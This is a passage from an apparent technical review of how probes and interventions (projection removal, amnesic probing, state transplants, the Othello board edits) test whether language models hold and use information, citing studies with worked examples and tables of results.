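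Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much probes' predictions overlap with output confidence in 14 models. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. For the smallest GPT-2, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. When Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the hidden state, the correlation fell to 0.289, a reduction of 44 percent. Across the 14 models, the average reduction was 60.3 percent, and the largest was 75.8 percent.

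These percentages apply to loss, not truth. Loss is calculated from the output probabilities, so one would expect confidence to account for much of it, and the share could be quite different for a probe that detects false statements. Some of the remaining correlation also reflected the output probabilities. It fell again, to 0.211, when Carmichael controlled for how evenly GPT-2 spread its probabilities over all the tokens.

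In some models, the hidden states held a signal that even a small neural network trained on the last layer couldn't recover. A probe trained only on Wikipedia text found about one in eight of the confident mistakes that output confidence missed on question-answering tests, while flagging 20 percent of answers. Other models had almost no such signal. It was present in Llama's 1B model but not in its 3B and 8B models, so a result for one model may not hold even for others in the same family.

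### Answer options scored one at a time

A weak output baseline can create a large apparent gap between hidden states and answers, even on multiple-choice questions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argued that models' hidden states contain more information about correct answers than their outputs reflect. Using 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. For each new question, they then chose the answer whose hidden state lay furthest along the resulting direction. In five models, this method beat the output baseline by up to 32 points on factual tests and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

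The output baseline scored each option by the probability of its text given the question, without listing the options together in the prompt. A correct answer with unusual wording could therefore get a low score even if the model would have selected it from a list.

Park and colleagues tested two of the same models on ARC-Challenge with the options listed, so their results allow a rough check. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

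| Model | Probability of the answer's text | Hidden-state direction | Choice from listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 80 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 59 | 85 |

The first two columns come from Armstrong and colleagues and the last from Park and colleagues, who used three options per question instead of four. If the models' mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, a fourth option would raise the error rate by about half, and the scores in the last column would fall to roughly 86 and 78 percent. Those scores are still higher than the direction's score for each model. The direction recovered knowledge that the output baseline did not measure, but the models could apparently express that knowledge by choosing from a list.

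Armstrong and colleagues also claimed that models represent different kinds of correctness separately, because the directions for different tests were nearly at right angles. Their results make this doubtful for factual questions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions from ARC-Challenge and a biology test had a cosine similarity below 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on the biology test by 20.4 points, while the biology test's own direction didn't improve it. The biology direction was probably a poor estimate, because the researchers had only 10 to 30 questions to base it on.

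The gap on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. Park and colleagues also found a gap of about 20 points using listed options, so a weak baseline can't fully explain it. But the gain depends on labelled examples from TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction from TruthfulQA examples added 41.5 points, while one from ARC-Challenge added only 4.8. The models may recognize popular misconceptions and repeat them anyway, or the probe may have learned from the examples what sort of answer TruthfulQA counts as correct, such as a cautious one. A classifier trained on the text of the same examples would help decide between these explanations.

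The direction did not help to choose among answers that a model had written freely. Armstrong and colleagues used it to pick one of five answers to each trivia question. The picks were right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's most probable answer. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 46.7 percent.

### Larger models and the strongest remaining evidence

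Most of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. In Villuri and colleagues' experiments, the gap between probe and margin almost disappeared as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights. But both had close to perfect scores at 4 billion, so a harder task might have shown a larger gap.

The few results for larger models are mixed. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3-32B with 200 answers per question instead of 1,000. The relative gap was 12.5 percent, about the same as for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a linear probe distinguished questions that a model could answer from ones it got wrong in all eight attempts. The probe's AUC was 0.953 for an 8B Llama model, 0.923 for a 12B Gemma model and 0.890 for a 31B Gemma model. This suggests that knowledge in larger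 models may be harder to read with a linear probe, but three models from two families can't establish a trend. The experiment also tested whether a probe can predict success, not whether the model knows more than its answers show.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) covers language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Linear models trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. Some of the gain could come from the labels, which reveal a statistic's typical range. But the researchers could also beat the written estimates without any labels for the statistic in question, by learning from other statistics, which is better evidence that the information came from the language model. These comparisons used only the number the language model wrote,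 so they don't show how much its output probabilities would have revealed.

A probe that beats a model's written answers is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since a biased threshold, a badly posed question or a failure to follow instructions can produce the same result. Gekhman and colleagues still provide the strongest evidence. They compare answers within each question, so difficulty can't explain the gap, and they include answers that the models almost never write. However, they don't include an output baseline that learns from the same labelled answers as the classifier. If the classifier still beat such a baseline in much larger models, it would be hard to attribute the difference to miscalibration.

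## Interventions: whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even if a probe beat every possible output baseline, it would not show that the information it finds affects the model's behaviour. A classifier probe is a separate program, and the model runs the same way without it. What later layers do with a hidden state has no effect on the probe's accuracy. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change something, such as its training data or its hidden states, and see whether its behaviour changes.

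A probe's accuracy in identifying information doesn't show how much of the hidden states that information accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a speech model. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but this doesn't mean the hidden states are mainly about speakers. The researchers therefore also predicted the hidden states from a list of features, then left out one feature and measured how much worse the prediction got. This puts the features on a common scale, but they acknowledge that the method is still observational and can't establish what the model uses.

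### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was natural language inference, using a collection of 392,702 training pairs. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. If every sentence has the same tense, tense can't help a network decide whether one sentence entails another. They called the result a control dataset. (A control task, by contrast, changes the probe's labels.)

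They compared each network with one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. One kind of network added up the word embeddings, and the others were recurrent networks, which read the sentence word by word. The probes then classified new sentences as past or present tense, or as singular or plural. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Property | Added embeddings: ordinary data | Added embeddings: property constant | Recurrent network: ordinary data | Recurrent network: property constant |
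|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.4 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 76.6 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 75.5 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The recurrent network in the table averages its hidden states over the sentence. Across all four kinds of network and all three properties, holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which the networks had taken from an earlier model. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent for the same recurrent network trained on all the data. Even then, varying the tense of the training sentences made little difference.

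Their automatic sorting produced tense labels that matched an existing set only 89 percent of the time, so it may have let some present-tense sentences through. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about it but did equally well on the task, which suggests that a network may keep useless information when it has spare capacity.

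These networks are much simpler than BERT, but they show that a probe can score highly on a property that is useless to the model. They don't show how often this happens in language models.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's hidden states. They first train a linear classifier to predict the property, which gives them one or more directions in the hidden states. They then remove each state's component along those directions. For one direction *w* of length one, the formula is

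*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

They train a new classifier on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a classifier does at most one point better than always giving the most common label. They then pass the altered states to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the right word.

In an invented example with two-dimensional hidden states, a classifier separates nouns from verbs along *w* = (0.6, 0.8). For a noun with the state (2, 1), the dot product with *w* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*w* = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6).

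| Word | Hidden state | Product with *w* | After projection | Product with *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Verb | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

The old classifier can no longer tell the two words apart. Whether the model's output changes depends on how the model uses the state. If it scores a candidate word by multiplying the state by (0.6, 0.8), the score computed from the noun's state falls from 2 to 0. If it multiplies by (0.8, −0.6) instead, the score stays at 1.

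The two altered states still differ, and a new classifier could use the difference if it held for other nouns and verbs, so the procedure has to repeat. But a second projection would reduce both states to (0, 0) and destroy everything else they contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, to see how much damage comes from removing that many directions, whatever they encode.

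These are their results, as percentages, for BERT-base when it could see the word it had to predict. The intact model predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
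| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The best evidence that BERT uses a property is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing this property did far more damage than removing random directions, including when BERT had to fill in a blank, as in its pretraining. In that test, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 33.3 percent when the property was removed, but only to 54.6 percent when random directions were removed. The mistakes are also consistent with BERT using part of speech. In one sentence, it replaced "and" with "rotate". Its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82.3 to 16.6 percent, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent.

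Phrase boundaries show the opposite. A probe could decode them about 25 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, but removing them from the last layer did not lower BERT's accuracy at filling in blanks. BERT may still use them earlier, because removing them from some of the middle layers did lower that accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They removed 738 directions from BERT-base's hidden states, which have 768 dimensions. That leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. For blanks, they removed 820 directions, more than the state has dimensions, and the targeted and random removals both scored 4.7 percent.

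Their most general claim is that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with how important the property is to the model. By their figures, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is about −0.09 across six properties. But the damage increases exactly in line with the number of directions removed, and subtracting the damage done by removing random directions raises the correlation to about 0.58. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that information can be decodable but unused.

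### Why removing one direction is not enough

Researchers often remove only the direction that a probe found. They take a large fall in performance as evidence that the model needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether removing that direction removes the property.

The experiments used small networks trained on three tasks. The parity task was to determine whether the number of ones so far in a string of digits was odd or even. The permutation task was to track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, and the bracket task was to count how many brackets were still open. Jiang trained five kinds of network four times on each task, making 60 runs. The five kinds included transformers (the design behind BERT and GPT-2), older recurrent networks, and Mamba, a newer design that updates a running state.

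After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of the 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. This can happen if, for example, a hidden state stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the first probe uses the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still recover *y*. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, but the state still contains *y* in both cases.

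Jiang correctly concludes that neither a fall in accuracy nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the property. But a large fall can still show that the model was using the copy that the researcher removed. Removing random directions with similar variance reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 0.4 percent, so general damage is unlikely to explain a large fall. The absence of a fall provides almost no evidence either way.

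Jiang then repeatedly removed directions from the 128-dimensional hidden states, as in amnesic probing, up to 100 in total. The last two columns give the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network lost.

| Task | Network | Fresh probe's accuracy after removal | Chance | Lost, property removed | Lost, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 65.6 | 50 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
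| Parity | Mamba-2 | 51.7 | 50 | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Parity | Mamba | 51.2 | 50 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Parity | LSTM (recurrent) | 85.9 | 50 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 19.4 | 17 | 96.8 | 3.9 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 31.4 | 9 | 93.2 | 58.6 |

On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and network lost between 78 and 98 percent. Removing a single direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9 percent in the main results, but an appendix lists losses of 19 and 32 percent for two of the parity networks, which would make the contrast smaller.

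The refitted probes also reveal a weakness in the new test. After the removal, the LSTM had lost nearly all of its ability, but a fresh probe still got parity right 85.9 percent of the time. By Jiang's standard, the loss doesn't show that the LSTM needed information about parity, because much of that information was still there. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit before a probe's accuracy fell to chance.

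In one Mamba run, by contrast, removing 23 directions reduced a linear probe to chance on parity, but the network still solved the task. It must have used something that linear probes couldn't detect.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be a poor place to test whether the model uses what the probe finds. In Pythia-160M fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction reduced performance most at layer 7, by 30.2 points.

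### Models that hold the truth and answer wrongly

If a model doesn't use information that a probe can decode, further training may teach it to. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models, which had mainly learned to predict text, with versions that their developers had trained further as assistants. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". For each statement, Laubrock took the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", much like the logit margin in Villuri and colleagues' work. The measure of how well this difference separates true statements from false ones is

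*d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank false statements above true ones. The maximum here is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, assistant | Answers, base | Answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
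| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable.)

The probes separated the statements perfectly in every base model, but the answers of four models separated them poorly or in reverse. A miscalibrated threshold can't explain this, because *d′* doesn't depend on the threshold. Further training repaired the answers of all four models, while the probes' separation stayed at or near the maximum.

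In another test, the six models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Further training made their answers worse, lowering *d′* by an average of 0.34. Probes could still separate the texts well, but so could a classifier that only counted words, so the probes' success did not show that the models had worked out who wrote each text.

Laubrock also trained probes for authorship on a base model and applied them to the assistant version, and vice versa. At the words of the text, this lowered *d′* by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. In the upper layers at the last position, where the model forms its answer, it lowered *d′* by 0.7 to 1.9. Many of the probes at the text had the maximum score, where a small loss wouldn't show. But on short chat messages, where most probes scored below the maximum, the largest loss for any model was still only 0.16.

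### Transplanting hidden states

Transplanting hidden states gives more direct evidence of where the two versions differ. Laubrock ran one version of a model on a prompt, saved its hidden states at a chosen layer, and inserted some of them into another version as it processed the same prompt. Laubrock compared base models with the versions that had just learned to imitate example answers, here called fine-tuned. These are results at layer 16 of 32, in *d′*.

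| Judgment | Version receiving the states | Before | Donor's own score | With donor's states for the text | With donor's states after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Apertus, base | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Authorship | Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Negated statements | Apertus, base | −0.87 | 4.15 | no effect | 4.15 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 2, base | 0.63 | 3.20 | 1.51 | 3.26 |

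Replacing the states after the text, where the model prepares its answer, was usually enough to transfer the difference between the versions. For Apertus, replacing the states of the text itself at this layer had almost no effect. This fits the idea that fine-tuning left the information in place but changed how the model turns it into an answer.

At layer 12, one of the lower layers, Laubrock replaced the OLMo 2 base model's states for the negated statement alone with those from the fine-tuned version. This transferred 82 percent of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement. In the other three models, the same kind of transplant transferred less, with maximums ranging from 19 to 45 percent.

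The OLMo 2 base model's states already allowed a linear probe to separate true from false statements perfectly, but the model's later layers made poor use of those states. The same layers produced much better answers when given different states for the statement. A linear probe can therefore decode information that the rest of the model may not use well.

A training experiment supports the idea that models can learn to use information they already have. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news article. The labels raised *d′* on new articles from −0.30 to 4.28, while probes at the words of other texts hardly changed. But on chat messages, the same training produced a *d′* of −0.58. A news probe fitted to the base model beforehand also got the chats backwards, and its scores had a rank correlation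 of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. With random labels, the correlation was 0.04. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to use a signal already in its hidden states, even where that signal was misleading.

### Changing the board in a model's hidden states

Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most philosophical theories of representation are based on two ideas, *information* and *use*. A state represents a cat according to the first idea if it correlates with the presence of cats, and according to the second if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Chalmers notes that neither idea seems to give a complete theory, so philosophers increasingly combine them.

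A probe gives evidence only that a model's hidden states contain information, and Chalmers repeats the common objection that correlations are easy to find. He describes how an intervention can give evidence that the model uses the information. Kenneth Li and others trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to determine from its hidden states which pieces were on which squares. If a researcher changes the hidden states so that the probe classifies the piece on square e4 as white instead of black, the network makes moves that suit a white piece there. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than probing alone that the network represents the state of the board.

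The result is more informative than a drop in accuracy after a removal, because many kinds of damage can make a network play badly, but few would make it play moves that suit one particular altered board. The experiment tests a specific prediction about how the rest of the network uses the hidden state.

It also depends on using a board game, where the researchers know the true position and so can label the training data for the probes and check the moves after each change. Chalmers points out that such labels are much harder to get in realistic settings, and that standard methods need a separate probe for each proposition.

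### Could the intervention create the effect?

An intervention may put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. A change in its output may then show how the model responds to interference rather than how it normally works. *Before the Choice* similarly argues that an intervention is evidence of a causal role only if it is selective.

Removing random directions is a good check for general damage, but removing a property may also remove others correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the true labels back as extra input and retraining its output step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9 to 97.3 percent, but for dependency labels it reached only 73.8 percent. The test can overstate recovery, since the true labels and the retraining can help even an undamaged model.

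A more serious problem is that an intervention can work through a path that is normally inactive. Jiang describes work by Makelov and others who found that changing part of a hidden state can alter the output as if a feature had changed, while really acting through such a path. Suppose that the first number in a two-dimensional state tracks a property but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is always zero in ordinary use. A researcher takes the state (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal with that of (1, 0). The result is

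(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The researcher would conclude that the model uses the property, although the property never affects the output in ordinary use.

A probe's direction is unlikely to involve a number in the hidden state that never varies, but it can rely heavily on numbers that barely vary. Researchers often rescale the hidden states before training a probe, and converting the direction back to the original scale gives these numbers extra weight. For a pretrained Mamba model on parity, Jiang found that the hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Researchers can easily measure this variance before intervening.

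Transplants use states that a real model has produced, but they can also create effects that neither version shows on its own. In the authorship test, the Apertus base model scored −0.42 with the fine-tuned version's states, well below either version's own score. Laubrock also built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. Ten of 36 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two originals on textbook summaries, compared with one of 28 on a set of factual statements. The models judged the factual statements well, so small disturbances would have been harder to see there.

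The objection is therefore stronger for some results than for others. It gives good reason not to trust the exact size of the authorship effects, which involve models that are close to guessing. But it doesn't explain the results for negated statements well, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to make Apertus rank almost every true statement above the false ones. The Othello result is also too specific to be general damage. However, the intervention may work through a path that is normally inactive, so the result shows more clearly that the network can use the altered state than that it normally relies on that state. Evidence that removing the same information damages normal play would help show that it does.

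### Whether prompt probes avoid the problem

A prompt probe avoids part of the problem because its result is the model's own output. If BERT fills a blank with "Florence", no further experiment is needed to show that the model used the information that led to that answer.

The answer doesn't show whether BERT used a fact about Dante or only a preference built into the prompt, as when it answered "bishop" for everyone. Researchers can check by changing or removing the subject, which intervenes on the text instead of the hidden states.

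A model can also use a fact to answer one question without having it available for others. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited GPT-J to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it, so the change affected more than one sentence. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", a failure that would be missed by testing only whether the model gives the tower's location. Chalmers takes such failures as a sign that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact.

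Like other interventions, a searched prompt such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" may put a model into states that ordinary writing never produces, so a right answer may not reflect how the model processes normal text.

A model that answers a prompt wrongly may still use the information the prompt tests for to do something else. For example, BERT's word predictions depend heavily on parts of speech, but BERT might still do badly when prompted to name a word's part of speech.
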